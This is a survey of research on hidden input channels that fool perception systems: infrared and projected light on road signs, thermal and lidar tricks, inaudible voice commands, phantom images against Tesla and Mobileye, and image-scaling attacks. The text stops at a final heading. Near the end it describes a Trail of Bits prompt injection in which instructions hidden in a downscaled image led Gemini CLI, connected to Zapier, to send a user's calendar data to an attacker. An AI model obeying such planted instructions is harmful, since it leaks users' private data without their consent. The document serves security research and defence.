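The researchers tested four cameras: two automotive models, a webcam and a general-purpose Raspberry Pi camera. They had to remove an infrared filter from one of the automotive cameras, so not every camera made for cars is vulnerable. The attack succeeded every time with all four cameras indoors, in dim light of 100 lux, with the camera three metres from the sign. An attack counted as successful if the software misread the sign or failed to detect it. The attacker could not choose the error, which varied with the colour each camera recorded. In example pictures from the four cameras,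 the software classified a stop sign as "yield", "no U-turn", "no entry" and "traffic signals".

Some of these results are more informative than others. For comparison, Sato and colleagues aimed the laser at random parts of the signs. Three of four models still recognized the stop sign every time, and the fourth failed in 20% of cases. But with a speed limit sign, random spots caused failures in 10% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The model that always failed had a mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, of only 18.3 out of 100 on ordinary signs.

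Outdoors, at least 80.5% of attacks succeeded against a vehicle moving at up to 13 km/h. The laser worked from up to 25 metres from the sign. Beyond that, the spot became too faint and spread out, and the success rate dropped to zero. Room light also weakened the attack, with each doubling of its brightness reducing the change in pixel values by the same amount.

A driver would probably see a normal sign. But the laser's wavelength was at the conventional limit of human vision, so someone close to the sign at night might see a dim red spot.

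### Patterned light that selects the wrong sign

Zimmer and colleagues projected a pattern of infrared light onto the sign, which let them choose which error the system made. They used ordinary infrared light instead of a laser. Most tests used a Raspberry Pi camera without a filter, four metres from the sign, or seven metres when they aimed to hide the sign completely. The light on the sign averaged 1,000 lux both indoors and outdoors.

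The table shows the success rates. For the stationary camera, each figure is the share of ten different patterns that worked. For the moving car, which approached from 30 metres away, it is the share of frames with the intended error.

| Intended error | Indoors | Outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as the lowest one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as the highest one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
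| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Ten patterns are a small sample. If the true success rate were 75%, all ten would still work in about 6% of such tests. The driving results also vary a good deal by chance. In the moving car, attacks meant to cause any wrong reading succeeded less often than attacks meant to cause a particular one, though they should be easier. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to small differences in the car's path and the hours between drives.

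With a second camera, an automotive model, nine of ten patterns caused the sign to be misread. Changing the recognition software had a larger effect than changing the camera. In simulations of near-darkness, patterns fooled the classifier they were designed for in over 95% of cases and a different classifier in 56% to 77%. The researchers assumed that an attacker could repeatedly submit images to a classifier and see its confidence in each answer.

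Daylight hinders the attack more than the outdoor results suggest. Those tests averaged 1,000 lux, which corresponds to a very dull day or the time around sunset, while direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux. In simulations with European signs, the attack made speed limits look like the lowest one in 92.5% of cases at 2,000 lux but only 41.1% at 4,000 lux. Its success rate in making a stop sign look like a speed limit fell from 69.2% to 15.1%. Headlights had no significant effect, because regulations limit how much light they may cast at the height of a road sign.

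### An infrared display in front of the sign

Kühr and colleagues' display, published in June 2026, consists of spinning blades that carry infrared LEDs. Advertising displays use the same principle with visible light: the blades turn so fast that the eye merges the moving lights into a picture. A camera records the whole pattern if its exposure lasts at least one turn:

t_exp ≥ 1 / f_rot

Here f_rot is the number of turns per second. A daylight exposure of 1 millisecond would require 1,000 turns a second, which is impractical, so the attack works only in low light. GhostStripe works better with short exposures because long ones blur its stripes, so no single exposure setting protects a camera from both attacks.

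The researchers used one camera without an infrared filter to record 30-second videos of a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5 to 20 metres away. They tested 12 recognition models on the videos, although only those trained on German signs could classify the speed limit. The table shows the share of frames in which seven of the models failed to recognise the stop sign when the display showed a full circle.

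| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-32 | 0% | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11 | 0% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The circle had almost no effect on two models, although another pattern fooled Faster R-CNN in every frame at 20 metres. Most of the other models recovered by the time the camera was 5 metres away. That may be too late, since a car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in about a third of a second.

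The two models the researchers studied most closely, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, usually classified the stop sign as "no vehicles". In Germany, that sign is an empty white disc with a red border, so a bright circle on a red stop sign looks rather like it. With the LEDs off and the blades still spinning, both models classified every frame correctly, so the infrared light caused the errors.

The circle worked at least as well at night, with car headlights on the sign. A more detailed pattern caused ConvNeXt small to make errors in every frame at 5 metres but in fewer than 1% of frames at 15 metres, because the exposure was too short to capture the pattern properly. A smaller display caused errors in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the drive, in five drives through an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h.

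A bystander could see the device, though not the infrared light. Kühr and colleagues describe the spinning blades as transparent, but the largest version was 30 centimetres across and had a motor in front of the sign. Like the other two groups that attacked road signs, they infer from the wavelength that the light is invisible and report no test with observers.

### Filters and software checks

An infrared cut filter is the most reliable defence. Kühr and colleagues recorded their display with two versions of the same camera, one with a filter and one without. The two models they tested misread every image from the unfiltered camera and none from the filtered one. The filter works independently of the recognition software, and it should also block infrared lasers and projected patterns. Light from visible LEDs would still pass through, but people could see it.

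The main drawback of a filter that blocks infrared is the loss of infrared light at night. This probably matters less for reading signs than for finding pedestrians, because most signs reflect headlights back towards the car. A car with several cameras could therefore have a filter on the one that reads signs and leave another unfiltered. Many security cameras instead have a filter that moves out of the way after dark. In a car, such a filter would protect the camera by day, when infrared attacks are already weak, and leave it exposed at night.

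Software can look for the false colour. Kühr and colleagues found more very bright red and blue values than green ones around the edge of the area that the infrared display saturated. A detector based on this pattern found between 55% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the test, and flagged two of about 27,000 harmless ones. But the harmless images came from the same test scenes, so they do not show how often neon signs or other coloured lights would cause false alarms. The colour pattern also has to be worked out separately for each type of sensor.

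Sato and colleagues' detector looks for laser speckle instead. It found 96% of attacks but flagged 6.7% of normal images, which would mean about two false alarms a second at 30 frames per second. It would not work against Zimmer and colleagues' lamp, whose light produces no strong speckle.

Zimmer and colleagues detect the attack by counting the separate shapes on a sign, since the attack's patterns add many. With a stationary camera, this reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% without flagging any clean images. In a moving car, 25.3% of attacked images still got through, and the detector flagged 3.4% of clean ones. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers chose each setting's threshold using the same images they tested it on.

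General defences against adversarial examples did worse. In simulation, smoothing the image or training the classifier on attacked examples reduced the patterned light's success rate from 95% to between 62% and 68%. Another method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the answer stays the same. This works poorly for speed limit signs, because covering a single digit can make the number unreadable. Sato and colleagues found that PatchCleanser gave a false guarantee in at least 33.5% of cases.

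### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record much longer waves, typically 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres, which warm objects emit themselves. They can detect a pedestrian in complete darkness or fog, and several developers of self-driving vehicles have adopted them. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified three weaknesses in these cameras and demonstrated them with a heat lamp. Ordinary heat sources, such as the sun or a hot exhaust, can cause similar problems.

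One weakness lies in equalization, the step that converts the camera's thousands of heat levels into the 256 brightness levels that detection software uses. Normally the camera limits how much of this range the most common temperatures can take up. If temperatures in the scene vary so much that none is common enough to reach a preset limit, the conversion becomes a simple linear scaling:

I_eq = α × 255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

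Here, I is the heat value of a pixel, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the picture, and α is a constant, 0.83 for one of the cameras. A pedestrian with a value of 7,300 in a picture whose values range from 6,500 to 7,500 has a brightness of 169. If a hot lamp raises the maximum to 14,500, that brightness drops to 21, and the pedestrian nearly disappears into the background. In the researchers' measurements, a lamp two metres from the camera reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91%, and a lamp 20 metres away reduced it by 50%.

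Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three cameras outdoors with three detection models. Without the lamp, the models found a pedestrian crossing in front of the camera at least 96% of the time. With the lamp on, they missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the cameras, day and night. The third camera uses a proprietary equalization method, and at night the best model still found the pedestrian in up to 46% of its images. When the cameras were on a car moving at 40 km/h, the models missed the pedestrian in at least 93% of images from the first two cameras and in 43% to 78% of those from the third.

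The researchers had chosen a setting that made the scaling linear on one of the two cameras with total failure. The 100% figure therefore shows what happens when scaling is linear. To estimate how often this occurs on the road, they examined three collections of thermal images and found that 19% to 61% of scenes would produce linear scaling at a typical setting.

Calibration is another weakness. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so the camera regularly estimates each pixel's error from a running average and subtracts it. If a hot object stays in the same part of the picture for long enough, the camera includes its heat in the correction. After the object has gone, a dark patch remains until the next calibration, usually two to five minutes later. When a heat lamp with a human outline was used, detectors reported a pedestrian who was not there. With the cameras on a car moving at 40 km/h,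 the false pedestrian appeared in at least 91.8%, 83.6% and 55.1% of images from the three cameras. The lamp first had to be within three metres of one camera and within half a metre of the other two, so a car would have to stand still close to it.

The remaining weakness is reflection inside the lens. A hot object can produce a ghost image on the opposite side of the picture, and a thermal camera's round opening preserves the object's shape in the ghost. Human-shaped ghosts caused false detections in 61% to 100% of images when the camera was still. The rate fell to between 24% and 76% when the vehicle moved, even at 2.5 km/h.

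Adding an ordinary camera did not solve the problem. In simulation, models that combined thermal and ordinary images still reported a calibration ghost as a pedestrian in up to 70% of cases and a lens ghost in up to 98%. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) warn that software often gives more weight to thermal images in the dark, when the ordinary camera is least able to correct them. They rate such attacks as highly practical. That seems fair for attacks that hide a pedestrian, which worked from many metres away, but less so for those that create false obstacles, which required a hot lamp very close to the camera.

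Bystanders would see a lamp that appears to be off. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say bystanders would feel its heat only within about a metre, but report no test of this with people.

The proposed fixes change the camera's processing. Ignoring sudden peaks in the range of temperatures restored pedestrian detection to between 96% and 100% with the one model tested. The camera can prevent calibration ghosts if it stops updating the correction for any pixel whose estimated error keeps rising. It can also remove lens ghosts by darkening the spot opposite a very hot object, and this removed all of them in the tests. People are not hot enough to trigger the darkening, so real pedestrians stay visible.

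### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light, usually infrared, and timing their return. If a pulse returns after time t, the object is c × t / 2 away, where c is the speed of light. This assumes the pulse travelled in a straight line. If a mirror deflects it to another object, the lidar places that object behind the mirror, at the full length of the bent path. A mirror can also direct pulses away from an obstacle, so the space looks empty to the lidar.

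*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirrors can deceive a lidar in this way. People can see the mirror but not the false object it creates in the lidar data. One proposed defence is to check the same spot with a thermal camera, which would show only the background temperature where the lidar reports an object. This works for a false pedestrian but not for every obstacle, since a real crate on the road may also be at the background temperature. Requiring an ordinary camera to confirm each object could also make the system ignore real obstacles, since the camera may miss them at night.

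### Ultrasound and microphones

Microphones can pick up spoken commands that nobody nearby can hear. The squaring that turns two high tones into an audible one can also recover speech from ultrasound. Suppose an ultrasonic tone of frequency f rises and falls in strength with a speech signal m(t):

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft)

All of this sound is above the range of human hearing. Squaring it gives

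s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² × cos(4πft)

The second term is still ultrasonic, so the filter after the microphone removes it. The first term equals ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)², which includes the original speech, m(t). The speech recognition software then receives a command that people in the room could not hear. Because the squared part of the output is small, the ultrasound has to be strong when it reaches the microphone, which limits the range.

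In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues gave inaudible commands to voice assistants including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, and to the navigation system of an Audi, from less than two metres away. A bystander would not hear the command but might notice the assistant's reply or a change on the screen.

The extra term ½m(t)² adds a distortion that ordinary speech lacks, which offers a way to detect such commands. Zhang and colleagues showed that a trained classifier could distinguish the recovered commands from real speech. A microphone that suppresses ultrasound before the squaring occurs would block the commands, just as an infrared cut filter blocks infrared light in a camera.

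## Projected and briefly shown images

A picture of a pedestrian projected onto a road is visible light that the camera records correctly, so an infrared filter, a global shutter or a faster frame rate would not remove it. People at the scene can see it too, but they may be looking elsewhere during the half second it appears, or they may recognise it as a picture and ignore it. Researchers call it a phantom if a driving system treats it as a real object. Only very brief phantoms can be hidden input channels in the strict sense, because a driver who dismisses a picture has still seen it.

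### Phantoms on roads and billboards

Early experiments used a device that warns the driver but does not control the car. In *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues projected speed limit signs onto a screen and drove past in a Renault fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera that reads road signs. The device accepted signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes. It also rounded some impossible speed limits to real ones, displaying 69 as 60 and 88 as 80. *MobilBye* concludes that the device does not ignore incorrect signs, yet it displayed nothing for 15 of the 21 numbers tried. On a city street with a 30 km/h limit, a sign projected from a drone made the device display 90.

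In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended the tests to two generations of the Tesla Model X's Autopilot computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. The table lists the main results.

| Phantom | System | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected onto a road | Tesla, HW 2.5 | braked |
| Lane lines projected onto a road | Tesla, HW 2.5 | steered towards the oncoming lane |
| Road sign projected onto a tree | Mobileye 630 | displayed a false sign |
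| Stop sign in a billboard video | Tesla, HW 3 | stopped in the road |
| Road sign in a billboard video | Mobileye 630 | displayed a false sign |

The pedestrian test took place on a closed road with the Tesla's cruise control set to 29 km/h. The car slowed to 23 km/h, according to the researchers' detailed account, though press reports described it as stopping.

In the billboard test that Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe in *Demo*, a 42-inch television on a campus road served as the billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for nine frames, or 500 milliseconds. (The two figures match only if the video ran at 18 frames a second, an unusual rate.) Autopilot stopped the car. This was a single demonstration with no success rate, and the paper reports no comparison run past the unaltered advertisement.

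### How long the picture has to last

An image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye, according to a WIRED report that Ben-Gurion University reprinted as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. The Tesla tests used stop signs on a white screen close to the car, so they did not measure how long a pedestrian, or a distant sign on a busy billboard, would have to be visible to fool the car.

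The projector in the Tesla test showed 24 frames a second, so durations could change only in steps of about 42 milliseconds. At that rate, 0.42 seconds is ten frames and an eighth of a second is three. In the 2019 study, 100 milliseconds was enough for the Mobileye and shorter displays failed. The later Mobileye test agrees with this if it used the same frame rate, because two frames would have lasted only 83 milliseconds, which is less than the 100 needed in 2019.

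A camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 12 pictures in 0.42 seconds, so the Tesla probably did not act on a single frame. Requiring the same detection in several frames removes momentary errors, but a flat picture can look like a pedestrian in every frame. The car also keeps moving during the wait. At 60 km/h, it travels about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and nearly 7 metres in 400, according to Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*.

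Half a second is long enough for anyone looking at the screen to see a stop sign, so whether a driver notices it depends on attention, unlike with fast flicker or infrared light. Nassi and colleagues used software to find parts of the video that were unlikely to attract attention. They call the brief sign hard to perceive, but report no test with observers in their account of the demonstration. A passenger, or a driver who glanced at the billboard, might well notice it.

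The longer projections are easier to judge. Kaspersky lists distorted perspective, uneven edges and unnatural colours among the features that help people recognise them as projections. An Ars Technica article, which Ben-Gurion University reprinted as *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, says most of the images would not fool a typical driver.

### Why a flat picture passes for an object

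An object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height f × H / Z on the sensor, where f is the focal length of the lens. A 1.8-metre pedestrian 20 metres away and a 0.9-metre picture of a pedestrian 10 metres away therefore look equally tall. From a single frame, software has to judge how far away an object is, and whether it is solid, by what such scenes usually contain.

Object detectors learn from photographs in which people have labelled the pedestrians, cars and signs. If those photographs rarely include posters or projections labelled as not real, the detector is unlikely to learn to distinguish a pictured object from a real one. It responds to outlines, colours and textures, which a good picture reproduces.

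The same mistake happens without an attacker. *EyeDAS* (2022) cites a press report about a Tesla that mistook a man on a bus advertisement for a pedestrian. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a Tesla reading a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light. In its own experiment, a Mobileye 630 PRO read a road sign hidden in a printed advertisement as genuine. A bystander would see an advertisement and could examine it for as long as they liked.

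Software that estimates depth from one picture can make the same error. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) presents 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that make flat surfaces look three-dimensional. The collection is designed to expose cases where patterns a model has learned lead it to misjudge the actual geometry.

A car's movement can reveal whether a pedestrian is real or a picture on a wall. When the car drives forward a distance d, the image of anything at distance Z grows by a factor of Z / (Z − d). Suppose a real pedestrian stands 20 metres away, in front of a wall at 40 metres. After the car has driven 5 metres, the pedestrian's image has grown by 33% and the wall's by 14%. If the pedestrian is instead a picture on a wall 20 metres away, the images of the picture and the wall both grow by 33%.

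A picture on the road gives itself away differently. If it stretches from distance Z₁ to distance Z₂ and the camera is at height h above a level road, the picture looks like an upright figure of height

H = h × (1 − Z₁ / Z₂)

With the camera at 1.4 metres and a picture that stretches from 10 to 20 metres ahead, the figure seems 0.7 metres tall. After the car moves five metres closer, the figure seems 0.93 metres tall, a third taller, whereas a real pedestrian's height would stay the same. The formula also shows that the apparent height H is always less than the camera height h, so a flat picture on a level road can never look as tall as an adult whose head is above the camera.

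*Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) explains that comparing views from a moving camera can distinguish a static display from a real scene with depth, but not a flat mirror from an opening of the same shape, because the reflected scene shifts just as a real one would. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) combines expectations learned from single pictures with matching between views, and reports accurate depth maps for several kinds of illusion.

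### When the sensors disagree

The Model X braked for the projected pedestrian even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have detected a solid object where there was only light. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED that Tesla had taken a "better safe than sorry" approach, acting on the camera alone when it showed an obstacle. He expected that ignoring obstacles the other sensors failed to confirm would cause some accidents.

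Charlie Miller, then head of autonomous vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, replied that the attack would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because lidar measures distance regardless of what a billboard shows. This is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto the road, but less so for signs. Lidar that only measures distance and speed can detect a billboard as a solid surface, but cannot read a speed limit shown on it. A car with lidar still needs its camera, or a map, to know what a sign requires. Nassi and colleagues did not test any vehicle with lidar.

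### GhostBusters

The researchers' own defence, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. After the car's detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks each examine one property of it:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A signpost is plausible, but the middle of a road is not.
- The surface network looks for textures that a sign should not have, such as bricks or leaves showing through a projection.
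- The light network examines brightness. A projected sign usually looks brighter than a real one, and headlights can wash out its details.
- The depth network receives the movement of each part of the picture between frames, which differs between a sign on a post and the scenery behind it.

A fifth network combines the results, which matters because some cues fail for some phantoms. For example, a real sign is flat, so a sign projected onto a smooth board may pass the surface and depth checks but be in an unlikely place.

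In tests, GhostBusters recognised 99.4% of phantom signs and never rejected a real one. A single network trained for the same task recognised 97.6%, so it missed four times as many. Adding GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors reduced the share of phantom signs they accepted from between 81% and 99.7% to less than 1% on average. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. GhostBusters' combination of networks was also more robust than any single network against eight methods of creating adversarial examples.

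These figures come from a narrow test. The images of real signs came from night drives through a city, and the phantoms were projected onto nine surfaces. The researchers trained GhostBusters on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, so the results do not show how well it would handle new surfaces, daylight or another camera. The test also did not include pedestrians, lane lines or signs on a video screen, although the billboard was one of the study's two main demonstrations.

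Zero false positives also leaves some uncertainty. A false positive here means that the car treats a real sign, perhaps a stop sign, as fake. If half of the 5,108 test images showed real signs, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.12%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. At 30 frames per second, that would mean one false positive for every 28 seconds a sign is in view. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because frames of the same sign resemble each other.

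### Projections that alter a real sign

A projector can also change a real sign. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected computed colour patterns onto a stop sign so that recognition software no longer detected it. This attack could make a car drive past a real stop sign, rather than stop for a phantom one.

Surrounding light limits a projector as it limits a flickering lamp. If A is the surrounding light and P is the projector's light, the projector can make the sign at most 1 + P/A times as bright. In the experiments, the projector delivered about 800 lux of white light to the sign. The table gives that ratio and the attack success rate, here the share of video frames in which the software did not find the stop sign. The researchers designed each pattern for the model they tested it on. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN search whole pictures, and the other two models classify signs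 already cut out of the picture.

| Surrounding light | Maximum brightening | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 times | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 times | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 times | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

On a sunny day, with about 18,000 lux on the sign, the same projector could brighten it by only 4%. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that a daytime attack would have to take place under a dark overcast sky or near sunrise or sunset. Projected phantoms have the same weakness. The Mobileye device accepted projected signs at every hour the researchers tried, but most often in the evening and at night. Digital billboards produce their own light and are legible in daylight.

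Lovisotto and colleagues also filmed the sign from a car approaching at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, in about 120 lux. Both classifiers failed in every frame, and the two detectors failed in more than 77% of frames. Dipped headlights made no noticeable difference. They ran the models on phone videos afterwards, so the test does not show how a commercial driver assistance system would have reacted.

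Knowing the target model matters more for patterns that hide a sign than for phantoms. An ordinary picture of a stop sign fooled commercial systems whose software the researchers could not inspect, but these patterns often fail on models they were not designed for. At 120 lux, the pattern designed for YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of frames but never from Gtsrb-CNN. At 300 lux, it hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 3.6% of frames.

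GhostBusters would not help against this attack, because it checks only signs that the detector has found. Even if it examined the whole scene, the stop sign would have the right position and depth. Retraining the classifiers on adversarial examples worked better. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.96% to 20.2% for Gtsrb-CNN and from 100% to 0.06% for Lisa-CNN, and accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than half a percentage point. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the retrained models. SentiNet, a defense that looks for a small patch with an outsized influence on the result, missed more than 93% of the attacks in every test because the light covers the whole sign.

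A bystander would see patches of coloured light on the stop sign, and a driver would probably still recognise it. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that an attacker could switch the light on for one car only, which would leave others little time to become suspicious. They did not report any tests with people.

### False lane lines

Lane markings are flat, so a lack of depth can't reveal that a line is projected, as it can with a pedestrian. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lines in front of small research vehicles that steered by a single camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. The vehicles deviated strongly from their course, while processing time and frame rate stayed almost normal. Software that monitors only the computer's workload would therefore miss the attack. Nguyen and colleagues write that the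 lines also look authentic to human observers, but cite no test of this.

Sunlight can also create lines that driving systems mistake for lane markings. In the study of light strips from a canopy, the researchers also moved a comma 3X running OpenPilot along a miniature road. The brighter the strips were, the earlier OpenPilot detected them as lane boundaries instead of the real markings. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how light through roadside railings can cast similar lines, and how cracks, repairs and tyre marks can also resemble lane markings. None of these requires an attacker, and drivers see them every day without thinking about them.

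### Whether phantoms are a flaw

According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye's executives told a reporter in a conference call that there was no flaw. The device had received an image of a street sign and accepted it, and they considered that good enough. They also objected to the word "spoofing", which they reserved for inputs that a person would not recognise as an attack. That definition would exclude a sign projected onto a building, though it might include GhostStripe's flicker. The reporter objected that no human driver would have accepted the sign. The executives said that in more automated cars, other information, such as GPS, would limit the damage.

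Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had activated an experimental stop sign function in the car, they told Threatpost in *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The researchers replied that this change had not affected the braking for the pedestrian or the steering towards the oncoming lane, and left the stop sign result out of that version of the paper. They later ran the billboard test with the newer HW 3 computer. In October 2020, Tesla wrote to them that Autopilot was intended only for a fully attentive driver who was ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people do not use it that way.

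The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. The researchers told Threatpost that phantoms are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, and blamed detectors that had not been trained to tell real objects from fake ones. Mobileye's position is reasonable for a device that only displays a speed limit, since the driver can ignore the display. Tesla's position is weaker because its cars also steer and brake. An attentive driver can correct the steering, as happened in the lane test, but can override sudden braking only after it has begun, when a car behind may already be too close.

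### Later hardware

The Tesla and Mobileye results describe systems from 2020 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the phantom tests on newer hardware. Tesla has since stopped using radar and relies on cameras alone, so its newer cars do not have the conflict between sensors that arose in the Model X.

The closest comparison is the reverse error, in which a picture hides an obstacle. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports on a test with a wall painted to look like the road ahead. In every run, a Model Y with an HW 3 computer failed to detect the wall, and the driver had to brake. A Cybertruck with HW 4 and newer software stopped by itself every time. The two vehicles had different cameras, computers and software, so the test cannot show which of these explains the result. It also does not show that the newer system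 would ignore a projected pedestrian, because braking for a painted wall is a different task from not braking for a picture.

In another test from 2025, SwRI, a research institute in Texas, placed a computer-generated image in front of a mannequin. The driver assistance system of an unnamed vehicle at first identified the mannequin as a pedestrian, then detected it inconsistently, and finally stopped detecting it. A bystander would have seen both the image and the mannequin.

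## Sampling in software after capture

Even when a camera records a scene correctly, the model can receive something different, because software usually samples the picture again first. A phone photograph may be 4,000 pixels wide, but VGG19, a widely used image classifier, accepts only 224 by 224 pixels. Software therefore computes a smaller picture, in which every pixel is a new sample of the original.

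Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, copies pixels at regular intervals and skips the rest. When it shrinks a picture by a factor of four in each direction, it keeps every fourth pixel of every fourth row, so the result depends on only one pixel in 16. A person who reviews the original mostly sees pixels that the model never receives.

Small objects can disappear this way by accident. Suppose a distant traffic light covers a square of three by three pixels. The chance that one of the copied pixels falls inside it is 3/4 × 3/4, or 56%, so the light is missing from the small picture in 44% of positions. By the folding rule, stripes that repeat every four pixels become a single flat colour, and stripes that repeat every five pixels come out four times as wide.

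### How much of the original counts

Most other methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified when such averaging still leaves parts of the picture unused. The software moves an averaging window, called a kernel, across the original in steps as large as the scaling factor s. If the kernel's width k is smaller than s, there are gaps between one position of the window and the next. With the same values in both directions, the share of the original that can affect the result is at most

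r = (k / s)²

or 100% if k is at least as large as s.

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries that prepare images for neural networks. The table shows the results of their formula for a picture shrunk to a tenth of its width and height.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 4% | 4% | 100% |
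| Bicubic | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bilinear scaling was the default in the machine learning frameworks examined, so a developer who changed no settings could get 4% or 100%, depending on the library. Pillow widens its kernel as the scaling factor grows, while the other two libraries keep it fixed for bilinear and bicubic scaling. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each block equally. The figures describe software from around 2019, and later versions may behave differently.

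Even a kernel that covers every pixel weights them unequally. Bilinear and bicubic scaling give pixels near the centre of the window much more weight than those at its edge.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) were the first to turn these gaps into an attack, in *Seeing is not believing*. They generated pictures whose content changed completely when common scaling software shrank them, and tested these pictures on several computer vision applications. In an example from *Decamouflage* (2020), a picture that looks like a sheep to a person becomes a wolf when it is scaled down for the network.

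Such a picture differs from an adversarial example because the network correctly labels what it receives, which is a picture of a wolf. Making the network more robust therefore doesn't help. The same picture works on any network that uses the same scaling method and input size, but an attacker has to know both. The attack can also corrupt training data, since someone who checks the images at full size does not see what the network will learn from.

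Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on VGG19 with 600 pairs of pictures. After scaling, the network's label matched the hidden picture in nearly every case, except with Pillow's bilinear method, where 87% matched. Few studies of hidden input channels have tested what people notice, but this one also asked 36 people which objects they could see in the full-size versions.

With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the hidden picture once the scaling factor exceeded five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants spotted it every time, because the attack had to change so much of the original that the hidden picture showed through. Participants chose from three possible objects, one of which was the hidden one. Ordinary users would not have this hint, so more of them would presumably miss the hidden picture.

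The attack suits uploaded files better than scenes filmed by a vehicle's camera, because in a file the attacker controls every pixel value exactly. If a camera filmed a printed copy, blur, noise and changing distance would probably prevent the altered pixels from matching the ones the scaling software keeps.

### Instructions that a user cannot see

Many newer models accept pictures of various sizes, but the services built around them may still shrink large uploads. These models also read text in pictures and may treat it as an instruction. Planting such text is called prompt injection. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes pictures that look ordinary at full size but contain readable instructions once the service shrinks them.

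The attack worked on Google's Gemini through its web interface, its programming interface and a command-line tool, Gemini CLI. It also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI service from another company. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work on each product but not how reliably.

In the most serious case, the researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets programs act on a user's email, calendar and other accounts. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the model followed the instructions in the shrunken version and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address without asking for confirmation.

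Google acknowledged the research but attributed the risk to users who switch off safeguards, not to the product's default settings. Trail of Bits says the default configuration for the Zapier connection approves every action automatically. Both statements can be true, because that configuration changes a setting in Gemini CLI, but a user who follows a standard setup may not realise that it removes a safeguard. Trail of Bits mentions no fix by any of the companies.

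A careful user would have had trouble noticing the attack. Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size original instead of the version the model received. Such a preview may be worse than none, because a user who checks it and finds nothing wrong trusts the upload. Anyone who investigates afterwards has the same problem if the service stored only the original. Trail of Bits does not report testing whether people can spot the instructions at full size.

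### Safer scaling and its limits

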